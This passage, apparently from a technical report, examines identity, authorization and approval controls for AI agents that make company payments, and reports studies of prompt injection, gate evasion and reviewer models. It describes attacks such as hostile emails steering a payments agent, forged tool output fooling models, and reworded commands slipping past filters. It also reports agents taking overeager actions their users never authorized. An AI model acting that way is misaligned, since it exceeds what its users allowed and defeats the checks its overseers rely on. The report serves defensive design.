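Role entries suit a company that restarts its agents often, because a replacement process gets the same identity without a change to the list. But they make separate copies of an agent hard to tell apart. How an administrator writes the entries determines whether a workload identity picks out one specific execution among thousands, as Otsuka and colleagues describe. In the process above, SPIRE stores one certificate per entry on each machine, so two copies of the supervisor that match the same entry on the same machine receive the same certificate.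 If one copy misbehaves, an administrator cannot tell from the gateway's log which one it was.

Instance entries solve that problem, but they can let an agent exceed its spending limit by restarting. Suppose the gateway gives every identity its own allowance of $2,500 a day for small payments. With role entries, all copies of the bookkeeping agent share one allowance. With instance entries, each restart creates a new identity with a full allowance, so an agent that crashes ten times a day could spend $25,000 without review. Spending limits must therefore apply to the role or the account, even when the entries name instances.

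A task entry grants the least access, since the permission ends with the job. It also needs the most administration, because something has to create and remove an entry for every job. Whatever does this becomes a target for attackers. Standards bodies have not settled the matter. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations.

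With all four, the agent can change while its entry stays the same. The company may have tested its payments supervisor with one model and prompt, then replaced both but kept the same role and certificate. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, point out that a key proves that the caller holds it, but not which code is running. They propose using the program itself as the identity. The owner registers a cryptographic commitment to the program, which works like a fingerprint, and the agent later proves mathematically that it is running the matching program. This prevents anyone from swapping the code behind a trusted name. It would also require the company to enrol the agent as a new one after every bug fix, which may be acceptable for a supervisor but would be tiresome for workers.

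A reasonable compromise for the company is to list roles, record the instance in the log and issue tokens that cover one task.

### What a valid credential leaves open

Suppose all of this works, and the gateway receives a payment call with a bound token that names the finance director and the payments supervisor. The gateway can verify that the call came from a program with the supervisor's key and that the authorization server recorded a delegation from the director. But, as with the two identical payments of 4,200 euros, it cannot determine whether the director's request or a stranger's email prompted the call.

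Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". Prompt injection changes what the model does without changing the program, the machine or the key, so it cannot be detected from the credential. Even without an attacker, the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so verifying an agent's identity cannot establish what it will do. Lin and colleagues' proof has the same limit for emails, which are inputs to the program rather than part of it.

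Credentials can carry some information about purpose. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a token describe a permission in detail, such as one payment of $4,200 to a named account. A supervisor with such a token could not pay a different account, even if the email persuaded it to try. The token limits what a misled supervisor can do if someone else supplied the details, such as a finance director who chose the payee from the supplier records. But if the supervisor requested the token after reading the email, the token will contain the attacker's account number and still have a valid signature.

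### The standards in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol matters most in practice because it connects so many agents to tools. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Authorization is still optional in the latest revision, released on July 28, and the rules for it apply only to tools that agents reach over the web, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A tool that runs on the same computer as the agent gets its credentials from its environment instead, often from the user's own account.

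The rules are fairly strict where developers use them. An agent's software must name the server it wants to reach when it asks for a token, and a server must refuse any token that the authorization server issued for a different server. A malicious weather tool therefore cannot take the token an agent sent it and use it at the payments gateway. If a login response names its issuer, software that deals with several authorization servers must check that the name matches the server where it started the login. Every web request must carry the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also records the removal of sessions, so a server may no longer infer who is calling from an earlier request on the same connection. This brings the protocol closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

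Under the rules, agents send tokens in the bearer format. A company can still bind those tokens with mutual TLS, which also uses that format, but DPoP uses a different one.

The advice on handling missing permissions needs care in a system with supervisors. When a token lacks a permission, the server should name the missing permission in its reply, and software acting for a user should then request a new token that covers it and everything requested before. If the gateway followed this advice after refusing a payment by the bookkeeping agent, its reply would give the agent's software the name of the permission to request next. The authorization server must also check the supervisor list, or it may grant the agent a permission that the gateway has just denied. Because these requests only add permissions, an agent's tokens also grow broader the longer it works, which works against least privilege.

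A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents, uses Agent Cards, which are files where an agent's operator publishes its name, skills, address and accepted authentication methods. The operator can sign the card so that readers can detect later changes. The signature doesn't prove that the agent has the listed skills, and presenting a copy of the card doesn't prove that the caller is the agent it describes. Otsuka and colleagues found that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols, with gaps in how long tokens last and what they cover. Zhou and Zhang similarly write that both protocols standardise endpoint authentication and coarse permissions. Neither protocol defines a supervisor role, so the company has to keep its own list of supervisors.

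The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and the RFCs above, has finished standards for the general problem, but its work on agents is still in draft. Otsuka and colleagues judged workload authentication to be the most mature area. They found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but has no standard way to follow authority through several agents. An IETF draft called AIMS combines existing standards into an architecture for agents, with credentials that identify both the agent and its user. Its security sections were still unwritten when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026.

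NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues' paper, published in February 2026, consists mostly of questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue and revoke its keys. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans a guide with working examples built from commercial products. The project will begin with agents inside an organisation and leave out agents from untrusted outsiders. That scope fits the company's three agents but would not help the company decide whether to let a supplier's agent submit invoices directly.

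### Enrolling, renewing and removing an agent

An agent must be enrolled with an identity before it can be added to the whitelist. The Model Context Protocol offers three ways for software to obtain an identity. The simplest is pre-registration, in which an administrator creates the identity in advance. This suits the company because it has three agents and knows all of them.

Pre-registration becomes impractical when thousands of unrelated programs connect to thousands of servers. Here the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends a method from an IETF draft, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026). The program's identity is the web address of a file that describes it. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the identity written inside matches the address. An impostor would have to take over the website to alter the file. The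 Model Context Protocol's maintainers distinguish open servers, which accept any such address, from protected servers, which accept only a whitelist of trusted domains or specific programs.

The method is weaker for programs on a personal computer, which often receive their login code at an address that refers to the computer itself. Another program on the same machine can therefore claim a trusted program's identity and collect the code. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* state that the files cannot prevent this on their own, and advise authorization servers to show users an extra warning.

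The remaining method, dynamic registration, lets any program register itself. South calls this a critical flaw, because an open registration page creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The July revision deprecated dynamic registration, but under the protocol's policy deprecated features remain for at least twelve months. The company can tolerate it only if receiving an identity and joining *W* are separate steps, and a person decides whether each program joins.

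SPIRE renews a program's certificate every hour as long as the program still matches its registration entry, which can continue for years after everyone has forgotten what the program was for. The whitelist entry therefore needs its own end date, perhaps 90 days away, and a named person who must justify any extension. The company should also review the entry when someone changes the agent's model, prompt or tools, for the reason Lin and colleagues give.

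Suppose an attacker takes over the payments supervisor. An administrator should first delete the supervisor from *S* and *W*, which stops its next call whatever credentials it holds, as long as the gateway reads the current lists and not a stored copy. Other steps can take longer to work. If the administrator deletes only the registration entry in SPIRE, the supervisor's current certificate can work for up to another hour. Revoking its token at the authorization server may not stop it right away either, because a gateway that checks signatures by itself will accept the token until it expires.

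The administrator must still revoke any OAuth refresh token separately, because it lets a program obtain new access tokens without asking a person again and can outlast many of the tokens it produces. The company must replace any API key that the supervisor could have read, since an attacker can use a copied key at the bank without going through the gateway. It must also cancel payments that the supervisor has already queued, because Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations can outlast the approvals behind them. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems, to update and revoke agents' identities everywhere. However, SCIM reaches only the systems that an organisation has connected to it, so it would not remove a key pasted into a configuration file.

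The company should also retire the old name. If next month's payments supervisor reuses that name, it will inherit every permission that somebody forgot to delete.

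## Enforcing the rule outside the model

Deleting a supervisor from the lists stops its next payment only if the gateway checks those lists before every payment and no payment can reach the bank without going through the gateway.

### One payment, step by step

In the company's original design, the supervisor calls the payment tool. In the version below, the bookkeeping agent submits the payment and the supervisor approves it, which adds separation of duties.

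```
on a request from caller:
    agent = authenticate(caller)
    role  = look_up_role(agent)       # worker, supervisor or none
    call  = freeze(request)           # a fixed copy of every field
    tier  = classify(call)

    if role is none, or tier is closed to agents:
        log(agent, call, "refused") and stop

    if tier is high-impact:
        approval = ask_supervisor(call)
        if approval is missing, expired, already used,
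           for a different call, or from agent itself:
            log(agent, call, "refused") and stop
        mark approval as used

    log(agent, call, "allowed")
    secret = vault.fetch(call.tool)
    result = run(call, secret)
    log(agent, call, result)
    return result to agent
```

Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks to pay the paper supplier $4,200. The gateway checks the agent's bound token and finds the agent listed as a worker on the whitelist. It copies the supplier's identifier, the amount, the currency and the invoice number into a record that no agent can edit, and uses this copy in every later step. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, recommends freezing the request this way. Without the frozen copy, an agent could change the account number after the gateway checks the request but before it makes the payment.

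The amount is above the $1,000 threshold, so the call is high-impact. This classification depends on someone having labelled the tools correctly. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone mislabels a state-changing tool as read-only. None of their 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action with correct labels, but 9,302 did with the wrong label.

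The gateway then sends the frozen copy to the supervisor, along with the invoice and the purchase record. The supervisor's answer needs its own valid credential, and the gateway ignores an approval from the agent that made the request. If the supervisor approves, the gateway fetches the bank credential from a vault, sends the payment without showing either agent the credential, and returns a confirmation number.

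The log should include refusals as well as payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording every decision, and adds the option of sending a call to a person for review instead of allowing or refusing it. Silverlock wants the entries to come from the gateway and the network, because an attacker who can mislead a model can also influence the model's account of what it did. Each entry should identify the task, the person behind it, the operation and the result. It does not need the full text of prompts, which may contain private information.

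Some gateways on the market already check requests against a list of allowed agents. LiteLLM's *Agent Permission Management* describes one that passes requests to agents over the A2A protocol. An administrator attaches a list of allowed agents to an access key or a team, and the gateway rejects requests to any other agent with a "403 Forbidden" error. If a key and its team both have lists, the key works only for agents on both.

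This whitelist controls which agents a key may call. The company could use it to let only the bookkeeping agent's key reach the payments supervisor, so that the mail agent could not submit its own drafts. It would not control whether the supervisor may pay. By default, if neither a key nor its team has a list, the key can reach every agent. This is risky because an administrator who forgets the setting leaves the system open, whereas under the company's rule an empty whitelist would stop everything.

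### Credentials that agents never hold

A worker that has the bank password can bypass the gateway. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this problem in an early version of its service for running agents. Code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker with those credentials could start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered narrowing the credentials' permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with limited access.

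Anthropic instead moved the tokens out of reach, into a vault outside the container. The model calls outside tools through a proxy, a program that forwards requests. The proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call.

Docker, which runs programs in containers, uses a similar method. The program in the container sees only a placeholder for the credential, and a proxy on the host machine inserts the real one as the request leaves. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on agents in healthcare, puts a separate proxy beside each agent, which also limits how often the agent can send requests, where they can go and how much data they can carry. An earlier audit there had found credentials scattered through configuration files, but with the proxy, the agent's container holds none.

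This arrangement prevents an attacker from copying a password and using it elsewhere later, but an attacker who controls the bookkeeping agent can still ask the proxy to make a payment. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) acknowledges this limit and lists action authorisation and human approval among the areas where risk remains. The paper reports a test of a commercial vault in which the agent's code names a connection and never receives a reusable credential. The test worked as intended, though the researchers ran it in their own account with read-only requests.

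*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares four secret managers and credential proxies with five schemes for delegating authority to agents. The managers and proxies kept secrets from the agent to varying degrees, but none tied an approval to one operation. The delegation schemes recorded who had authorised what, but left the agent with a credential it could reuse. The paper's own protocol combines the two approaches. A requester proposes an operation, an authoriser approves it, and a custodian uses the secret. The custodian stores the secret in encrypted form, and the approval carries the key that unlocks it, so a thief who took only the stored files could not use the secret. The authoriser is usually a person but can be an agent, which would let the payments supervisor fill the role.

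The company can also use network rules to block every connection from the agents' machines to the bank, so that a bug in the gateway's tool checks does not let agents connect to it. Silverlock advises building the tool checks and network rules to fail independently, but notes that both usually take their policy from a common source, which must refuse calls when it breaks.

### Three jobs for the supervisor

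The company can put the supervisor in three different positions, which determine how much damage a misled supervisor can do.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who runs the payment | Effect of misleading the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor pays | The supervisor | The supervisor, through the gateway | It can start any payment that the gateway permits |
| Supervisor approves | The supervisor | A simple program | It can approve a wrong payment that a worker has proposed |
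| Supervisor plans | Fixed rules | A simple program | It can propose only what the rules will accept |

When the supervisor pays, it can correct a mistyped reference without sending the draft back. But it has access to the payment tool while it reads email, so a persuasive message can lead directly to a payment that nobody drafted.

If the supervisor can approve payments but not propose them, an attacker also needs a worker to propose the payment. *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that write their own programs, applies this rule to code. No party both writes and runs a program, and the approval specifies the program's exact bytes. In an example from *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a gateway stores an invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. The agent proposes sending the invoice to an approver. A policy engine checks the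 complete request, and a separate executor, the only component that can send email, verifies the approval before retrieving and sending the invoice.

In Ma and Schmid's tests, the executor refused all 25 forged, altered or reused requests and accepted all four legitimate ones. They also ran 629 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. With no defence, 31.5 percent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0.64 percent (four attacks) with SecureClaw. All four used actions that the policy allowed, and in three of them the attacker had chosen the person affected. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with SecureClaw, 60.8 percent instead of 70.1 percent. Fixed rules gave the approvals, so the tests show what a separate executor adds but not how well a supervisor model would judge requests.

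In the remaining arrangement, the rules make the decision and the supervisor's opinion does not count. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested this with payments. Uchibeke's company, APort, had run a public contest with $6,500 in prizes in which people tried to make an agent at a simulated bank send money to a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke replayed the 4,371 attacks against 14 models, with and without a program that checked each transfer against a fixed policy. The main comparison covers the settings in which the policy allowed only certain recipients:

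| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Attempts with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Payments to forbidden recipients | 140 | 0 |

The models rarely paid a forbidden recipient even without the check, and five of the 14 never did. All 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and 67 of them came from a single session. In 112 of the failures, the attacker's message included fake output from the bank's verification tool confirming that the recipient was approved. This trick worked on seven of the models. It did not affect the check because the check compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation.

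The experiment had no ordinary customers, so it does not show how many honest payments the check would block. The 25,370 completed payments went to approved recipients, which is all the rule required, but they may not have been legitimate.

*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into fixed checks, found the same strength and gap. In its banking tests, three rules covered nearly everything the attackers tried, because most attacks depended on who received the money or who supplied a password. None of the 572 attack runs succeeded. But the rules did not cover a payment diverted to someone the account had paid before. At the company, this would be a payment to a fraudster already in the supplier records, or a second payment to a real supplier.

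*Sapien* (2026) has a language model write a policy for each task before the agent starts work, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. A separate program enforces the policy on every call. Hostile emails the agent reads during the task therefore can't influence the policy, although the model can still write a bad one by itself. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that all the enforcement mechanisms assumed an honest policy author and none addressed mistakes in the policy.

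The company's best choice is probably to combine fixed rules with a supervisor. The rules would run first and refuse any payment to an unlisted account or above a limit. The supervisor would then check what fixed rules can't, such as whether an invoice makes sense, and a simple program would make the payment. The supervisor could veto a payment that the rules allow but could not override a refusal. A misled supervisor would therefore be no worse than no supervisor, as long as nobody relaxed the rules because there was one.

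### Jing's experiment

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how much each layer of such a system contributes. The actions were file operations and commands on a Windows computer rather than payments. Jing divided the work among four roles. A planner drafts actions. A policy gate, which is a conventional program with a file of 17 rules, allows each action, denies it or asks a person. An executor checks the approval again before running permitted actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

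Actions reach the gate either as command text or as structured records that contain an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments. Jing assumed that the attacker controls everything the agent produces but cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log.

The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran eight variants of the system. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised operations that could actually run, for five of those variants:

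| Set-up | Attacks permitted, of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| String-matching gate | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full architecture | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full architecture with a file check | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

A string-matching gate looks for patterns in a command's text, so rewording the command can get past it. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code, which found that 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of disguise. Structured records should help, since the gate has no command text to interpret. The variant that accepted only structured records permitted 22.2 percent of attacks, but this is weak evidence because only 18 of the attacks could take that form.

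The sandbox made the largest difference after the gate. It limits which files a program can change, and the operating system enforces the limit when the program tries to change one, however the agent wrote the command. Jing points out that the four roles did not produce the whole improvement. The company's closest equivalent to the sandbox is the cap at its bank.

The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary work. The gate allowed changes in the workspace and in a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed them only in the session's working folder, so some tasks passed the gate and failed at the sandbox. Jing's raw figure was 11 refusals, but five were read-only tasks that a real sandbox would not have blocked.

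These figures come partly from a model of the sandbox, so Jing also ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6 percent) took effect. This is close to the predicted 7.7 percent, but partly by coincidence, since none of the five attacks predicted to succeed were among the five that did. One attack deleted a decoy file outside the permitted area without any warning, because the real sandbox controlled deletions less strictly than other changes. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks with it on and off, and it stopped 45 that took effect without it. Rashidi had found no paper that compared isolation with access control on a shared benchmark, and this test goes some way towards such a comparison.

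Jing also tested instructions instead of a gate. Three models, claude-opus-5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and gpt-6-astra, received a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each then judged 150 of the cases five times. The models permitted openly dangerous operations in 78.1 percent of readable answers and disguised ones in 94.7 percent. Even at the setting meant to make their output most repeatable, five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, depending on the model.

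The 78.1 percent figure makes the models look worse than they are, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent might approve its own request. The prompt told the models to ask, so a model that asked was following its instructions. For example, gpt-6-astra asked for confirmation in 32.7 percent of all its calls and was still scored as permitting every dangerous operation. The figure applies to a system in which nobody answers and the agent goes ahead anyway. The models would have done better if a person had answered each request, but Jing does not report by how much. Jing counted the gate's requests in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, although the gate faced all 313 cases and the models only a sample.

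The study does not show how often a supervisor model would approve a bad request, which is the main question about supervisor agents, because a rule program made the decisions. The benchmark starts with actions that an agent has already proposed, so it does not measure how often a real agent would propose them. Jing also excluded collusion between agents, which a company with three agents from the same vendor has to worry about. All the tests ran on one computer with one operating system.

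### Approving exactly what will run

Jing's tests exposed four defects that design reviews had missed. One lost log entries when several programs wrote at once, and with eight writers it lost up to 31 percent of them. Another made part of the gate crash and refuse everything, so the failure looked like strict enforcement. The other two involved approvals, and both could easily occur in a payment system.

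In one, the gate approved a description of an action without checking the file the action would use. An agent could get approval, replace the file and then run the new contents. Two of seven variants of this attack deleted a decoy file. The company would have the same defect if its supervisor approved "pay the invoices in the November file" and the bookkeeping agent could still edit the file. Jing fixed the defect in the gate by recording a fingerprint of the file at approval and having the executor recompute it before running anything. After that, none of the seven variants worked, and the share of approval attacks the system blocked rose from 61.3 to 90.3 percent.

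Ma and Schmid's system applies the same idea to a whole request. Let ρ be the request, including the action, the caller, the session, the recipient and the version of any document involved. The gateway computes

$$m = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k, \text{Canon}(\rho))$$

Canon writes the fields in one standard order and format, so equivalent requests look the same. HMAC-SHA256 is a fingerprint function that also needs a secret key *k*, which the agents do not have. The approval contains *m*, and the executor recomputes it from the request it is about to run. If anyone has changed one digit of the account number, the two values differ and the executor refuses to run the request.

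An action that exactly matches its approval can still have effects the approver did not expect. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) studied a coding agent whose user had approved a command to save certain work. The project contained a script that ran automatically with that command and added another file. In 9 of 20 runs, the command saved a change the user had not meant to include, even though the command ran exactly as approved and no attacker was involved. Wang built an approval token that covers the agent, the session, the tool and its arguments, among other fields. The token stopped a different agent or a later session from using an approval, but it did almost nothing to prevent side effects like this one. Wang designed the project to produce this problem, so the rate does not predict how often it happens in practice. A narrow payment tool has much less room for hidden effects than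 a command line.

### Using an approval once

The last of Jing's defects let an agent reuse an approval. The system blocked 77.8 percent of replay attempts before the fix and all of them afterwards. The defect was hard to see because each replay looked like an ordinary approved action in the results. In Jing, the executor itself now records that an approval has been used, so a failure in a later clean-up step cannot make the approval valid again.

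At the company, a reusable approval for $4,200 would let the bookkeeping agent pay the same supplier every day. The gateway also has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive together, the gateway could accept both before marking the approval as used.

Even a single-use token can allow a double payment. Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has one confirmation to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent asks again, and because the old token is spent, the issuer creates a new one. Another $500 then leaves the account on the same approval, even though each token was used only once.

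To see how often agents would make the second request, Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials in which the outcome of an action was uncertain. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of them:

| What happened to the first attempt | Agents that proposed the action again |
|---|---|
| The reply got lost | 58.0% |
| The call timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24.0% |

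These rates cover only cases where something has already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often ordinary payments would repeat. But networks do lose replies, so a payment can repeat without an attacker.

The remedy is a lasting record of the approval that does not depend on any token. Xu and colleagues' ledger stores the action, the confirmation and the number of times the action may take effect. Before calling the bank, the gateway changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" and attaches a fixed reference to the payment. If the bank's reply is lost, the gateway retries with the same reference, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. If the bank does not support repeated references in this way, the ledger can limit how many payments the gateway approves, but it cannot guarantee that only one takes effect.

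*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, counts an approval as used even when the tool fails. This is the cautious choice, but the agent then needs a new approval to try again. If a payment to a supplier goes through but the tool reports an error, a supervisor that sees only the error message may approve a second attempt, and the supplier gets paid twice.

The ledger has a related weakness when the approver is a model. It must treat each new confirmation as a new authorisation, because the company may owe the same supplier $4,200 twice. If the bookkeeping agent resubmits a payment and the supervisor approves it again, the ledger treats both payments as legitimate. The company can prevent this by including the invoice number in the frozen request and having the gateway reject any second payment for the same invoice.

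## How well supervisors judge requests

The gateway can verify that a listed worker proposed a payment, that the supplier is on the approved list and that nobody has paid the invoice before. The supervisor has to decide whether the payment serves the task the finance director set. If the director asked the agents to pay November's invoices, the supervisor must work out whether a bill dated 2 December counts, whether the goods arrived and whether $4,200 is a plausible price for the paper.

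### What the supervisor reads

Suppose the bookkeeping agent sends the supervisor the summary "paper supplier, $4,200, matches the order". If the agent misread the invoice, a supervisor that sees only the summary will probably approve the mistake, but one that compares the invoice with the purchase order can catch it. The gateway should fetch both documents, because a worker that chooses the evidence can leave some out.

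Developers differ on how much else a reviewer should see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting where a second model approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't argue its case, and removes the tool results because they may contain injected instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching unauthorised actions when it saw this material. But without it, the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or invented it.

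In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge recorded actions, with a statement of which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel. When the models couldn't see tool results, they approved 60 percent of the forbidden cancellations, because the command contained only a job number, and the owner's name was in an earlier tool result. When they could see tool results, they approved 4 percent.

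AWS also recommends showing human reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. The company's supervisor needs the original records for the same reason Yang and colleagues' models do, but it does not need the worker's explanation.

### Two kinds of error

A false approval is a harmful request that the supervisor approves, and a false refusal is a good request that it refuses. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the supervisor approves 10 percent of harmful requests and refuses 2 percent of good ones. It then approves 1 harmful request, refuses the other 9, and also refuses about 200 good ones. Only about one refusal in 23 is correct, so a person who checks the refusals will mostly see good requests and may get used to overruling the supervisor.

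Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. This supervisor decides 98 percent of requests correctly, but one that approved every request would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Whether 200 false refusals are too many depends on how their cost compares with the losses the supervisor prevents. At $5 of staff time each, they cost $1,000, while stopping nine fraudulent payments of $4,200 each saves $37,800. If fraud were a hundred times rarer, the same supervisor would save only $378 on average, and its false refusals would still cost about $1,000.

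### What the developers report

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that judges only actions that would leave the sandbox. The table gives both companies' results. Overeager actions are those an agent takes while trying to help but without the user's authorisation.

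| Reviewer | Test set | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Claude Code | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Not given | 0.9% refused |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% missed |
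| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Not given | 0.7% missed |
| Codex | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | Not given | 3.9% missed |

The two false-refusal rates are not directly comparable. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer refused 7 of the other 720, which is about 1 percent of the reviewed actions and 0.07 percent of all actions.

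Some of the miss rates also depend heavily on how the developers counted. In the MonitoringBench figure, a case counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in the whole run, which is easier than refusing one particular payment. The injection figure covers three types of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose from 0.7 to 9.8 percent, although they considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

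The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to the company, because it comes from mistakes agents made in real work. It is also the least precise, since with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

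Claude Code's reviewer has two stages, which show the trade-off between the two errors. A quick first stage missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions and flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary calls. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut the false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. On the 10,000 requests above, the first stage alone would let through 0.7 harmful requests on average and refuse about 850 good ones. Both stages together would let through 1.7 and refuse about 40. A company that makes large payments might prefer to use only the first stage and have a person review what it flags.

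### Vague requests

Yang and colleagues' independent test produced much higher error rates. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 computer-administration tasks. The tasks came from a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues built to test Claude Code's reviewer (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). The requests are deliberately written without limits on what the agent may do. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits.

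The Claude Code reviewer approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that its agent proposed, the Codex reviewer approved 78 of 84, and the Qwen Code reviewer approved 28 of 35. No reviewer blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Many of these errors were unavoidable, though, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

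Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold alone could not achieve. Switching to a stronger reviewing model helped much less. Codex then approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to judge any of the cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a refusal.

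The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a busy director's instructions often won't be. The results also varied between runs. The Claude Code reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. Jing found similar disagreement between runs.

Even with the limits stated, Codex approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it rated as poorly authorised in one run, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. The company can avoid this by requiring the supervisor to refuse any unauthorised payment, however small.

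Examples can make a rule clearer. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested twelve small models built for yes-or-no decisions. Eleven of them caught 79 to 89 percent of violations when given only definitions of the rules. When examples were added, they caught 96 to 99 percent and raised fewer false alarms. The twelfth caught only about two thirds even with examples.

The finance director could replace "pay November's invoices" with "pay invoices dated November, from approved suppliers, for goods we have received, to the account in the supplier record". The supervisor can check each of those conditions. Stating the limits would also help the workers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

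### Human approvers

A company that distrusts a model's judgement can have a person review requests instead. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they accepted 97 percent by August. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. A perfect approver would accept 99.9 percent of the 10,000 requests in the example above.

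An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89 percent. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

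Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have come from a change in who was answering, since people who click quickly see more prompts. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes could not damage anything of their own, so an accountant handling the company's own money would probably do better. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making automatic review the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

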